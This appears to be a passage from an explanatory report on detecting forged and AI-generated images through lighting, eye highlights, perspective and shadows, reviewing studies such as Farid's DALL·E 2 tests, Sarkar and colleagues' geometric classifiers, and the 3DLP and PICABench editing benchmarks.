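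Deliberate retouching is a more serious problem. Farid argues in *Photo forensics from lighting environments* that a forger can't easily correct inconsistent lighting, because light interacts with three-dimensional shapes while most editing happens in two dimensions. This is a good argument for a whole face but a weaker one for an outline. Fan and colleagues altered a computer-generated ball only near its edge, and the five coefficients then matched those of a different lighting environment almost perfectly.

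Nearby lamps violate the assumption of distant light. In the first experiment by Riess and colleagues, the lamps stood about 1.5 metres from each person, so the light reached different parts of the body from different directions. They calculated that this alone could cause an error of up to 9.4°. They considered the error manageable because their lamps were at least 45° apart, but it would matter if an examiner treated a 15° difference as evidence.

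### Different lights with the same shading

Even perfect measurements of a matte object leave the lighting partly unknown. If three equal, distant lamps surround a matte ball, all in one plane and 120° apart, moving each lamp to the opposite side of the ball leaves the shading unchanged. For example, at the point that directly faced the first lamp, that lamp supplied a brightness of 1 and the others supplied none. After the move, the first lamp supplies none and the other two supply 0.5 each.

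The same happens everywhere on the ball. Moving one lamp to the opposite side changes the brightness at any point by **l** · **n**, and the three changes add up to zero because the arrows **l** cancel. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan proved more generally in 2001 that matte shading preserves none of the lighting's odd orders above one, so nobody can recover them from the shading. Highlights on a glossy ball would reveal the move, as would shadows cast on the walls.

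An outline reveals even less because it can't measure three of the nine lighting coefficients, including *c₄*, the balance between light from the front and light from the back. Fan and colleagues changed those three and confirmed that a test based on outlines could hardly distinguish the new lighting from the old, while a test using all nine could. They recovered the missing dimension by estimating an object's shape from its shading. Eric Kee and Farid had earlier recovered it for faces by fitting a three-dimensional model.

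### How a highlight gives the direction of a light

The cornea, the transparent front of the eye, behaves like a small convex mirror. A mirror reflects light at the same angle at which it arrives, so the normal at a specular highlight lies exactly midway between the direction to the light and the direction to the camera. If **v** is an arrow of length 1 towards the camera, the direction to the light is

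**l** = 2(**v** · **n**)**n** − **v**

Light reflects off the eye at the same angle at which it arrives, so if the eye's surface at a highlight faces 10° to the right of the camera, the light is 20° to the right. In *Exposing Digital Forgeries Through Specular Highlights on the Eye* (2007), Johnson and Farid used this law to expose composites of people who had been photographed separately.

The examiner first has to know which way the eye is turned. The outer edge of the iris is nearly a circle and appears in the picture as an ellipse that narrows as the eye turns away. If the ellipse is 0.9 times as wide as it is high, the eye has turned about 26° sideways. A standard model of the eye's shape then gives the normal at the highlight, and the formula gives the direction to the light.

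When a picture shows several eyes, the program looks for the single light position that best fits the light directions estimated from them. It measures how many degrees each direction is off from that position, then uses a statistical test to check whether the average error is too large for a genuine photograph.

Some composites can be identified without any calculation. In Scientific American's *Digital Forensics* (2008), Farid recalls a picture of *American Idol* stars that a magazine was about to publish in 2006. The highlights in the stars' eyes differed so much that looking at them was enough to identify the picture as a composite.

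Ordinary snapshots are much harder to test. Saboia, Carvalho and Rocha (2011), in *Eye Specular Highlights Telltales for Digital Forensics*, tried the method on 60 genuine photographs and 60 composites, mostly of more than three megapixels. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error were equally common, it misjudged 48% of the pictures, barely better than guessing. They added three more measurements, including whether all the eyes implied the same camera position, and trained a classifier on them. Their best version still misjudged 37% of the pictures. By the earlier reasoning about odds, failing a test with that error rate multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 1.7 (63 divided by 37).

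Low resolution explains much of the difficulty. The front of the cornea can be modelled as part of a sphere with a radius of 8 millimetres, and the iris as 12 millimetres wide. If the iris covers 30 pixels, the highlight in the 10° example is only 3.5 pixels from the centre, and misplacing it by one pixel changes the direction of the light by about 6°. With an iris 120 pixels wide, the same mistake changes the direction by 1.5°. A face with a 30-pixel iris is almost 400 pixels across, larger than most faces in a group photograph. Saboia and colleagues also mention eyelids that hide part of the iris and unstable estimates of the focal length. Eye-tracking research has similar limits. According to *GlintMarkers* (2026), earlier studies recovered recognisable scenes from corneal reflections only under favourable conditions, such as high-resolution photography, flash or a distance of about one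 metre.

### Matching highlights in GAN portraits

For a single portrait, an examiner can compare the two eyes directly, without the geometry. Hu, Li and Lyu (2021) automated this comparison in *Exposing GAN-Generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights* to detect faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading face generators before diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

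The highlights should match under three conditions, which Hu and colleagues call the portrait setting. The line between the eyes must be parallel to the camera's sensor, the lights must be far away, and both eyes must be able to see every light. Their program finds the face and the circular edge of each iris, then keeps the pixels that are much brighter than the iris around them. It slides one eye's highlights over the other's and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. Identical highlights score 1, while highlights of 40 and 50 pixels that share 30 pixels score 30/60, or 0.5.

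Hu and colleagues compared 500 real faces from Flickr with 500 faces made by StyleGAN2, all at 1024 × 1024 pixels. In the generated faces, the highlights in the two eyes often differed in number, shape or position. Scores for how closely the highlights matched separated real from generated faces with an AUC of 0.94.

That is a strong result for a single, easily explained measurement, but the faces were large and mostly frontal, and all the fakes came from one generator. Hu and colleagues warn of false alarms when a light is very close or visible to only one eye. The directions from the two eyes to a lamp half a metre away differ by about 7°. This moves the lamp's highlight by about half a millimetre relative to that of a distant window, so sliding one eye over the other can't align both highlights at once. The test also can't be applied to eyes without highlights. The survey *GAN-generated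 Faces Detection* (2022) calls the assumptions strong too. It adds that the eyes in the first GAN faces often had no highlight or a plain white blob, a sign of fakery that StyleGAN2 largely removed.

A simpler comparison did worse on similar material. At the University of Hull, Adejumoke Owolabi and Kevin Pimbblet borrowed the Gini index from astronomy, where it measures how unevenly a galaxy's light is spread over the pixels of its image. The index runs from 0, when the light is perfectly even, to 1, when it all falls on one pixel (Royal Astronomical Society, *Want to spot a deepfake?*). Owolabi and Pimbblet calculated it for the reflections in each eye and compared the two values. Ryan (2024), in *The key to detecting deepfakes may lie within deep space*, reports that about three in ten verdicts were wrong, again on Flickr portraits and faces from a single GAN. The AUC of 0.94 in the study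 by Hu and colleagues would correspond to about 14% errors if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. One likely reason for the Gini method's higher error rate is that the index ignores where the bright pixels are, so a highlight on the wrong side of one eye may not change it.

### Faces from diffusion models

For diffusion models, the evidence about eyes is less direct. *Qualitative Failures of Image Generation Models and Their Application in Detecting Deepfakes* (2023) collects examples of reflections in pupils and glasses that do not fit the surrounding light, but gives no rates. *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.739 for a neural network that received only the mirror-like part of the light from the whole face. This suggests that these faces reflect light with some errors a detector can use, but the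 network did not specifically compare the two eyes. Neither result justifies assuming that the 0.94 from StyleGAN2 holds for portraits from current generators.

Shading provides more direct evidence. In *A Geometric and Photometric Exploration of GAN and Diffusion Synthesized Faces*, Boháček and Farid (2023) fitted three-dimensional models to real and generated faces and used them to estimate the lighting. According to Farid's summary, the nine lighting coefficients for diffusion faces deviated noticeably from those for real faces, while GAN faces were nearly indistinguishable from real ones. In diffusion images, the lighting also differed between faces and objects placed side by side, sometimes in ways that were not visible.

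The same GAN faces could therefore have realistic shading but mismatched reflections in the eyes. Shading covers the whole face and changes smoothly, so a generator can copy it from typical portraits, but to match the reflections, it must coordinate a few pixels in separate places.

### Why lighting gives weaker proof than geometry

Geometric tests need a tolerance too, but an examiner can largely derive it from the likely marking error. In a lighting test, the lighting estimated from two objects in a genuine photograph will differ even if the examiner marks them perfectly, because real surfaces are never perfectly matte and real lamps are never infinitely far away. The normal size of this difference depends on the materials and the lights, so the threshold has to come from other photographs, and its reliability depends on how closely they resemble the disputed one.

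In some cases, the difference in lighting is clear. Fan and colleagues analysed a composite in which a forger had added two swans to a picture with umbrellas. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lighting differed by less than 0.05 between the two swans and between two umbrellas, but by 0.30 to 0.48 between each swan and each umbrella. A difference of 0.15 would have been much harder to interpret, and a juror could not have checked any of these figures with a ruler.

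Passing a lighting test is also weak evidence that an image is authentic. Daylight usually comes from above, and Farid notes that photographers typically keep the light behind the camera. Two people photographed at different times and places may therefore have nearly the same shading, and a composite of them could pass even if the forger made no effort to match the lighting.

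## Surveys of geometric errors in generated images

To learn how often generated images fail a geometric test, someone has to run it on many of them, ideally alongside comparable photographs. Farid began in 2022 with small batches of images from DALL·E 2. A group led from the University of Illinois then used trained classifiers to examine hundreds of thousands of images, and other teams have since counted visible mistakes in the output of newer generators.

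### Kitchens, cubes and mirrors from DALL·E 2

For the perspective paper, Farid wrote prompts that would produce testable geometry and analysed 25 images from each. One prompt asked for a kitchen with a tiled floor. All 25 kitchens had the fault described earlier, in which the worktop's vanishing point did not match the floor's.

Another prompt described three cubes on a sidewalk on a sunny day. DALL·E 2 gave the cubes crisp shadows, and it left the shadows out when the prompt specified a cloudy day, so it had evidently learned when shadows belong in a picture. Most of the shadows looked right at first glance, but in each of the 25 sunny images, no single light could have cast them all. Sometimes the error was obvious without drawing any lines, because a shadow had the wrong shape or was detached from its cube.

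Mirrors were even harder to get right. When Farid asked for a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror, the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene in 22 of 25 images. Farid drew lines on two images with more believable reflections to check their geometry, and both failed. Prompts with other objects and mirrors gave similar results. Farid attributes this to mirrors being rarer in the training images, which is plausible but not tested in the paper.

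Farid describes the structures and shadows as locally consistent but globally inconsistent. Neighbouring tiles are consistent with each other, but a floor and a worktop on opposite sides of the room are not. An examiner should therefore compare objects that are far apart, since the edges of a single object may well be consistent even in a generated image.

Finding 25 failures in 25 images is strong evidence despite the small sample, because if only 88% of such images failed, that result would occur about 4% of the time. But the figure applies only to these prompts, which Farid chose because they produce testable geometry. He also set no numerical limit for an acceptable miss, and he did not test photographs of real kitchens the same way, so the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

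Farid based his forecast that full perspective consistency might be only a matter of time on Google's Parti, another generator of that period, whose images became much more realistic as its developers increased it from 350 million to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But he also notes that people are poor at noticing perspective errors, so images could come to look more real without becoming geometrically correct. He suggests that developers could use this weakness by deliberately building slight perspective errors into generated images to make them easier to identify.

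### Garden spheres and their lighting

A month later, Farid examined the lighting in DALL·E 2 images. The test used concrete garden spheres, whose surface normals are easy to calculate. Farid generated 50 images of them and found 50 photographs by searching the web with nearly the same words as the prompt. For each sphere, a program estimated the nine lighting coefficients. It then divided the other eight by the first, which represents uniform light, to remove the effect of overall brightness.

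On average, the generated lighting was fairly realistic. The eight coefficients' median values in the generated images had a linear relationship with those in the photographs that accounted for 80% of their variation (*R*² = 0.80). The coefficient for light coming from both in front of and behind the camera differed most, at 0.09 in the generated images and −0.13 in the photographs. The lighting also varied more among the generated images than among the photographs.

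Farid then checked whether the lighting agreed within a single image. Ten generated gardens each contained five usable grey spheres, giving ten pairs per garden and 100 comparisons. Across these pairs, *R*² was 0.54 for the uniform coefficient, 0.69 for the three first-order coefficients and 0.65 for the five second-order ones. Farid concluded that the lighting was less consistent within images than between generated images and photographs.

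That comparison is weaker than it looks. The 0.80 relates medians, which smooth out the errors in individual estimates, whereas the lower figures relate single estimates. Farid also had no photographs of spheres scattered in a real garden for comparison. Some of the disagreement may arise because the spheres are made of different materials, as Farid acknowledges for the uniform coefficient. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shedding Light* that the study covered only outdoor scenes and relied on manual inspection. In their own benchmark of 16 newer and older models, lighting accuracy had not improved over time.

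### Half a million photographs and their generated counterparts

Drawing lines by hand is too slow for large collections, so Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise generated images from their geometry. They presented the work, *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, in 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

The researchers started with 400,000 photographs of bedrooms, kitchens, dining rooms and living rooms, and 125,000 outdoor photographs from two collections of street scenes. Captioning software described each photograph, and image generators produced new pictures from the captions, so the generated set covered much the same subjects as the real one. The main generators were Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Kandinsky 3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α, all from 2023.

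A classifier given whole images might succeed by recognising pixel traces, so Sarkar and colleagues first trained an ordinary image-recognition network to do that. Trained on Kandinsky images, it classified 97.4% of indoor test images correctly. For their hard test images, they then chose those it had misclassified or classified with low confidence, about 6% of the generated indoor images.

They trained three further classifiers, again on Kandinsky images and photographs, without showing them any pixels:

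- **Shadows.** Existing software finds objects and their shadows. The classifier sees only their silhouettes.
- **Perspective fields.** A network estimates which way is up at each point of the image and how far that point lies above or below the horizon. The classifier sees a map of these estimates.
- **Line segments.** A line detector finds straight edges. The classifier sees only the segments and their positions.

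Sarkar and colleagues report AUCs from 0.72 to 0.97 for these classifiers. The highest values come from test sets that include easy images. On images that the pixel classifier could not classify with confidence, the best geometric classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 indoors, 0.84 outdoors and 0.80 on the combined set. On images that the pixel classifier got wrong, the best AUC was also 0.82.

These results are impressive for classifiers that had no access to the images, and they clearly used information that the pixel classifier had not used. They would be of limited use for screening, though. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.84 would catch only about 18% of generated images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

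The supplement to *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!* contains a tougher test. The researchers collected 500 indoor and 500 outdoor photographs dated between May 2023 and March 2024, so that the classifiers could not benefit from peculiarities of the older photo collections. They then tested the Kandinsky-trained classifiers on images from three other generators. The AUCs were as follows:

| Generated images | Shadows | Perspective fields | Line segments | Pixel classifier |
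|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α, indoor | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| PixArt-α, outdoor | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| SDXL, indoor | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SDXL, outdoor | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| DeepFloyd IF, indoor | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| DeepFloyd IF, outdoor | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The pixel classifier scored highest in every row. For outdoor scenes, the shadow classifier was not much better than guessing on SDXL images, and all three geometric classifiers did poorly on DeepFloyd images.

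### What the classifiers may have learned

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the generators could not reliably reproduce the geometry of real images. Their results show that the two sets of images differ in their geometry, but the AUCs alone do not show that the generated images break the rules of perspective or shadow.

Suppose a generator tends to show rooms straight on, from standing height, with long unbroken ceiling lines. A classifier could learn to recognise the generator by these views even if every image were geometrically perfect. In the supplement, simple statistics such as the number and average length of line segments or the number of shadows separated generated images from photographs with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75, which is evidence that differences of this kind exist. They need not be errors, because a room can have fewer shadows than usual without breaking any physical law.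 The full classifiers did much better than these statistics, but they could also have learned subtler differences in layout.

The extraction tools are another possible cause. A window frame in a generated image may waver by a pixel or two, so that the line detector breaks one long edge into three short segments. The line classifier could then learn that short segments indicate a generated image. It would be detecting a pixel-level flaw, even though its input contains only lines. The screening reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a line detector may react to traces that the pixel classifier missed. The researchers also screened only the test images, not the training images.

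The DeepFloyd results fit these doubts. A shadow that points the wrong way is an error in any generator's images, so a classifier that had learned to recognise such errors should have worked on DeepFloyd images too, unless DeepFloyd made far fewer errors or very different ones. Classifiers trained on DeepFloyd images recognised them reliably but did poorly on images from other generators. Each generator's images seem to have their own geometric patterns. In the table, the geometric classifiers also tend to do best on the same generators as the pixel classifier, which would make sense if both were partly measuring how closely a generator's images resemble those from Kandinsky 3.

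The best evidence for real violations comes from individual images. Sarkar and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision. In a room generated by SDXL, it highlighted a coffee table whose shadow fell in the wrong direction. In a street scene from Adobe's Firefly, two buses cast shadows in opposite directions. An examiner could confirm these errors with a ruler, but the researchers concede in their supplement that the supposed errors in some other highlighted areas are hard to check. They also selected the examples and did not count how often a highlighted area contained a measurable error.

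In another of their results, from 19,588 indoor SDXL images in a hard test set, all three classifiers identified 54% as generated, and at least one did so for 98%. This does not mean that 98% of the images contain a geometric error. The table with these figures does not include the number of real photographs the classifiers would flag at the same settings.

Farid measured specific contradictions, but in only 75 images and without photographs for comparison. Sarkar and colleagues had many generated images and photographs, but did not measure whether any particular image was physically possible. Farid thought larger models might be enough to fix geometric errors, while Sarkar and colleagues speculated that this would take structural changes to generators, not just more training data.

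### Counts of visible errors in newer generators

*Analysis of errors in generative image and video models* (Mai, 2025), a master's thesis by a co-author, again presents the finding as a difference between populations of images. Its abstract mentions no newer generators. More recently, researchers have mostly asked people to mark whatever looks wrong.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, had 12 trained annotators outline flaws in about 3,000 images from 13 generators, with three annotators checking each image in turn. Of the 18,202 flaws they marked, more than half concerned edges and shapes, and only 299 (1.6%) were violations of physics. At most about one image in ten therefore had a marked physics violation. The newest generators in the set, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, date from 2024.

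The study's annotators marked only six violations of physics in at most 200 SDXL images, although the geometric classifiers had identified nearly all of their SDXL images as generated. Either people overlook most geometric errors or the classifiers were responding largely to something else, and both may be true. FLUX.1-dev, which is newer than SDXL, had 38 violations in at most 200 images, so the counts don't show steady progress. But the numbers are small, and a picture with more shadows and mirrors offers more chances to find an error.

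Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, studied a harder set of images. They generated more than 3,000 pictures of people with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept the 450 that best passed for photographs. They annotated the 218 that participants in an online experiment identified correctly less than 80% of the time. Only 20 of these, or 9%, showed violations of physics, a category that included diverging shadows, misaligned reflections and warped perspective. Anatomical, stylistic and functional flaws (such as a strap that merges into a jacket) each appeared in nearly a third.

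People who count errors by eye probably miss many of them. Most of Farid's cube shadows looked reasonable, but they all failed once he drew the lines. The figures of 1.6% and 9% therefore show how often people noticed a physical error. The share of images that would fail a measured test could be much higher.

Other large surveys do not count errors in shadows and reflections separately. For *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled 343,269 generated images, and the share with at least one flaw ranged from 37% for FLUX.1-dev to 60% for Stable Diffusion 3. The main categories cover anatomy, the shape of objects, attributes such as colour and proportion, and the way things touch or overlap, but none is specifically for shadows, perspective or reflections. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), which includes images from the newer Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 [klein], puts impossible reflections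 and shadows in the same category as unreadable text and objects that defy gravity.

Researchers who have assessed perspective separately have relied on impressions. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), human raters scored six generators on scenes such as railway tracks, streets and libraries. FLUX.1 scored highest, at 8.61, and the study describes most of the models as excellent. It calls Stable Diffusion 3 the worst, but in its table of human scores Ideogram 2.0 is last with 5.56, while Stable Diffusion 3 has 7.50. A measurement of vanishing points would have been easier to interpret.

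Reflections still appear to be a weak point. *OmniPhys* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 generators with 1,551 prompts about mechanics, optics and the properties of objects. Each prompt described a physical situation without stating the outcome, and the generator produced four images. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then checked each image against a list of expected outcomes, and an image counted as correct only if it passed every check. Xu and colleagues describe optical reflection as a bottleneck for all the generators. But the vision-language model did not test the geometry by drawing lines between objects and their reflections, so it may have missed small geometric errors, and the errors it caught may have been glaring.

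Papers that introduce repair methods contain clearer examples. In *MirrorVerse* (2025), a chair's reflection generated by an earlier method faced the wrong way and looked cut out and pasted into the mirror. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) reports that its method can improve on existing editing models, particularly in the parts of a mirror where geometry determines what must appear. In *Refracting Reality* (2025), FLUX could not correctly show the background seen through a transparent object. It left out the objects behind or drew something that did not match the rest of the scene. Researchers introducing a repair method have a reason to present difficult cases, so their papers show that errors occur but not how often. The same applies to *ControlVP*, which used test images selected for their incorrect vanishing points.

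Individual fakes offer similar evidence. Creative Bloq describes a convincing picture of a courier office that the researcher Henk van Ess posted as a challenge. The edges of the labels on a television box did not share a vanishing point with the box itself. Viewers also found that the person seemed to have a third leg, and that the size of the 50-inch screen was printed on the box as 144 centimetres instead of 127. The perspective error is evidence that the image is fake, but the other two errors were enough to show it.

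As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured vanishing points, shadows and reflections in a representative sample of images from the generators of 2025 and 2026. DALL·E 2, SDXL and Kandinsky 3 are now mainly of historical interest, and their failure rates may not match those of current models. No systematic count supports either the claim that current generators still routinely break perspective or the claim that they have stopped doing so.

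Such a count would be feasible but laborious. Researchers would need to fix the prompts and the permitted measurement error in advance, and analysts would have to mark generated images and comparable photographs without knowing which were which. With 200 images per generator, an observed failure rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Kee and colleagues' trained analysts needed 30 minutes per picture. At that rate, analyzing 200 images from each of ten generators and one shared set of 200 photographs would take about 1,100 hours.

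## Controlled tests of lighting in current image editors

Edited photographs are easier to check for errors than wholly generated scenes, partly because a generated scene has no correct version to compare it with. If a researcher photographs a room with a lamp off and then on, the second photograph shows what a generator should produce when asked to switch on the lamp in the first.

*Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) presents 3DLP (3D-anchored Light Probe), a benchmark built from about 1,000 such pairs of indoor photographs.

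### One lamp, switched on and off

The lamp was a round bulb on a floor stand, about three times as bright as an ordinary household bulb. The researchers kept both the bulb and the foot of the stand in view, because a generator can place shadows correctly only if the picture shows where the lamp stands. They photographed the lamp in five positions from each viewpoint. For each picture, the camera took two series of nine exposures, from dark to bright, and software merged them to record deep shadows and bright areas with little noise. One pair took about five minutes.

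Each generator received one photograph of a pair and had to produce the other. Küchler and colleagues tried 14 prompts and chose one for each generator that it followed reliably. Six generators performed the task well enough for the main comparison: Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 from Google, FLUX.2 Max and FLUX.2 Dev from Black Forest Labs, Qwen-Image-Edit from Alibaba and GPT Image 1.5 from OpenAI. Two others, Bagel and OmniGen2, sometimes switched the wrong lamp or changed nothing.

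### Comparing the change in light

Comparing the generated picture with the real one pixel by pixel would be unfair because the prompt does not specify the lamp's exact brightness or colour. Some generators also darken the whole picture when they add a lamp, as a photographer would by shortening the exposure. Conventional similarity scores penalise these differences and can even reward a generator for leaving the photograph unchanged. When the task was to turn the lamp on, the unedited lamp-off photograph scored 0.922 on SSIM, one such measure, while the best of the six generators scored 0.877.

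Küchler and colleagues therefore compare only how the light changed. Let *D* be the brightness of a point in the lamp-off photograph and *L* the brightness that the lamp adds there. Because light adds up, the point's brightness in the real lamp-on photograph is *D* + *L*. If a generator gets the lighting right but uses its own exposure *k* and lamp strength *c*, the point's brightness in its image is *kD* + *cL*. The calculation uses separate values of *k* and *c* for red, green and blue, so they also cover changes in white balance and lamp colour.

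The next step is to divide both pictures by the lamp-off photograph, which gives two ratio images:

*R* = 1 + *L*/*D*
*G* = *k* + *cL*/*D* = *cR* + (*k* − *c*)

The real ratio *R* is how many times brighter each point became. On a matte surface, the division cancels the surface's colour, since a dark carpet, for example, reflects the same share of the light in both photographs. If the generator's output is correct, *G* differs from *R* only by a scale factor and an offset that are the same everywhere in the image.

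To remove those two constants, the program subtracts the median from each ratio image and divides the result by the median distance from the median. The standardised intensity error (SIE) is the average absolute difference between the two standardised images.

Suppose five points have real ratios of 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5. The median is 2 and the median distance from it is 1, so the standardised values are −1, −0.5, 0, 1 and 3. A generator that makes the lamp half as strong (*c* = 0.5) and darkens the picture by a fifth (*k* = 0.8) produces ratios of 0.8, 1.05, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.8. Their median is 1.3 and the median distance from it is 0.5, so the standardised values are the same and the SIE is zero. If the generator makes the brightest point too dim, at 2.3 instead of 2.8, its standardised value falls from 3 to 2 and the SIE rises to 0.2.

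The program leaves out overexposed pixels, areas that the lamp hardly reaches, and windows, since the view outside may have changed between exposures. A second score, the low-frequency error, measures how the light fades across surfaces by comparing how quickly the ratio changes from pixel to pixel, ignoring the sharpest edges.

### Results for six generators

Lower errors are better in the table below. The columns marked "best 80%" contain the main results.

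| Generator | Turning on, best 80% | Turning on, all images | Turning off, best 80% | Turning off, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.813 | 1.247 | 0.769 | 1.012 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.882 | 1.377 | 0.871 | 1.127 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 1.239 | 1.790 | 0.982 | 1.194 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 1.571 | 2.193 | 1.303 | 1.509 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 1.747 | 2.640 | 2.136 | 2.423 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.336 | 3.005 | 1.887 | 2.091 |

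An SIE of 0.813 means the standardised brightening was wrong by an average of 0.813 units per pixel, where one unit is the median distance used in the calculation. A generator that changed nothing when asked to turn the lamp on would score about 40. By comparison, even GPT Image 1.5 made most of the required lighting change. Küchler and colleagues describe the best generators as remarkably consistent with real-world physics.

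The main results omit the worst fifth of each generator's images to exclude cases in which the generator did not carry out the requested edit. But all six completed the task in more than 80% of images, so the cut also removes some images in which the generator made the requested edit poorly. The omission hardly affects the ranking, but these poor results matter most to an examiner. The averages for Nano Banana Pro imply that its omitted fifth had a mean turn-on error of about 3.0, nearly four times that of the rest. Some of those images may still be physically consistent, since a generator can turn on the wrong lamp and still light the room correctly from that lamp.

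Low-frequency error varied much less between models. On the turn-on task, it ranged from 1.641 for the two Nano Banana models to 1.933 for GPT Image 1.5.

The error also varied with the type of lamp. In a separate set of 150 images, Nano Banana Pro's turn-on error was 1.210 with the round bulb, 2.160 with a shaded lamp and 3.607 with a light bar. Part of this increase reflects missing information, because an unlit lamp may not show how it spreads light. When the model had to turn off the shaded lamp or the light bar, the input already showed the pattern of light, and the errors were lower than for the round bulb.

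### Where the errors occur

To see how distance affects the results, the researchers divided each scene into six bands by how much lamp light actually reached them. The brightest band received 16% to 100% of the maximum, and the next received 6% to 16%. Light from a small bulb weakens with the square of the distance, so if all surfaces were matte and faced the lamp, a point receiving 16% would be 2.5 times as far from the lamp as the brightest point, and one receiving 6% would be about four times as far.

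On the turn-on task, every generator's SIE increased as the lamp light weakened. Küchler and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate when light takes long, complicated paths. The low-frequency error was also lowest in the brightest band but stayed roughly constant across the others, so the generators still made the light fade fairly naturally in distant parts of the room.

The researchers also outlined shadows, highlights and difficult materials by hand. When the generators turned the lamp on, they differed most from one another in mirrors and least in the highlights that the lamp cast. The score depends on how much light is missing or added, so a missing highlight counts for far more than a missing shadow. The larger differences in mirrors therefore do not show that mirrors are the hardest material.

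Individual images show more clearly what goes wrong. In one room, GPT Image 1.5 left a plant right beside the bulb unlit. In another, all six generators removed a highlight on the floor when they turned the lamp off, but none gave it the right position and shape when they turned the lamp on. All four generators whose results the paper shows failed to reproduce the lighting in a glass cabinet full of glasses, because some of the light had bounced several times before reaching the camera, though Nano Banana Pro's version still looked quite convincing.

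Edits that turn a lamp off can also leave traces. FLUX.2 Max left the shadows of a staircase in place after turning off the lamp that cast them. In another scene, Qwen-Image-Edit made the opposite mistake, changing a wall highlight and chair shadows that came from other light sources.

### PICABench and its questions about regions

3DLP covers a single kind of edit. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *PICABench*, covered many more, with 900 edits that include removing objects, adding them and changing the weather. Four of its eight categories concern light:

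- **Light propagation** asks whether shadows have the right direction, length and softness and fall on the right objects.
- **Light-source effects** asks whether a new or altered lamp colours and brightens its surroundings plausibly.
- **Reflection** covers mirror images and highlights.
- **Refraction** covers the distortion of a background seen through glass or water.

Because no photograph shows the correct result of these edits, annotators marked the regions where physical evidence should appear, such as the floor under a removed chair. The language model GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions for each edit, and people reviewed them. A vision-language model then answers the questions about each marked region of the edited image. The score is the percentage of answers that match the expected ones.

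These results are for five generators given short instructions that do not mention the physics. GPT-5 judged the outputs. "Overall" also includes the four categories unrelated to light.

| Generator | Light propagation | Light-source effects | Reflection | Refraction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 62.95 | 73.15 | 68.13 | 62.28 | 67.05 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 60.53 | 70.62 | 70.32 | 57.02 | 66.16 |
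| Seedream 4.0 | 62.71 | 65.50 | 65.77 | 53.51 | 61.91 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 62.95 | 61.19 | 62.90 | 55.26 | 58.29 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 54.96 | 57.41 | 57.50 | 36.40 | 48.93 |

GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro were added to the table later. Seedream 4.0 had the highest overall score on the original leaderboard, which the *PICABench* website still displays. The two newer models raised the best overall score by about five points and the best score for light-source effects from 66.04 to 73.15. The best score for light propagation, which covers shadows, did not change, because GPT Image 1.5 only equalled Qwen-Image-Edit.

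GPT Image 1.5 scored higher when the prompt also described the expected physical result, rising from 73.15 to 83.56 on light-source effects but only from 62.95 to 67.31 on light propagation. On these figures, a forger who knows where a shadow belongs would gain a little by describing it in the prompt.

The scores depend heavily on which model judges the images. When the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced GPT-5 as the judge, GPT Image 1.5 scored 56.60 overall and Nano Banana Pro scored 56.06. Both scores fell by about ten points, but the order stayed the same, and the two generators were less than one point apart with either judge. The percentages are useful for comparing generators under one judge, but they are a poor guide to how many images contain a physical error.

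### Why GPT Image 1.5 is first in one test and last in the other

The different mix of tasks can't explain the whole disagreement. PICABench includes instructions such as "Turn on the lamp on the bedside table", one of the samples in *From Statics to Dynamics* (2026), and this is nearly the same request as in 3DLP. GPT Image 1.5 has the highest PICABench score in the category for lamps, yet the largest 3DLP error for turning one on. (It did better than FLUX.2 Dev at turning the lamp off, so the two tie for last place overall in 3DLP.)

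The benchmarks differ most in the standard they apply. Suppose a generator switches on a bedside lamp and draws the shadow of a water glass 20° away from its true direction. The image would still pass a question about whether the glass casts a shadow away from the lamp. In 3DLP, every pixel that is wrongly bright or wrongly dark adds to the error. 3DLP also counts mistakes that a question may not cover, such as a wall that is slightly too bright in one corner.

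PICABench measures whether the lighting is plausible, and 3DLP measures whether it is correct. Pu and colleagues validated their PICABench score by showing that it correlates with human preferences. General preferences also favoured GPT Image 1.5 for a time. In 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, which ranks generators by users' blind votes, placed it first with a rating of 1270, ahead of Nano Banana Pro with 1250. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons, so voters preferred it only slightly.

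Plausible and correct lighting overlap. Küchler and colleagues showed 19 people pairs of edits by different generators. When the edit was to turn the lamp on, people preferred the version with the lower SIE in 70% of comparisons, and in 78% of those with the largest difference in SIE. Given that much agreement, it is surprising that one generator came first in one test and last in the other.

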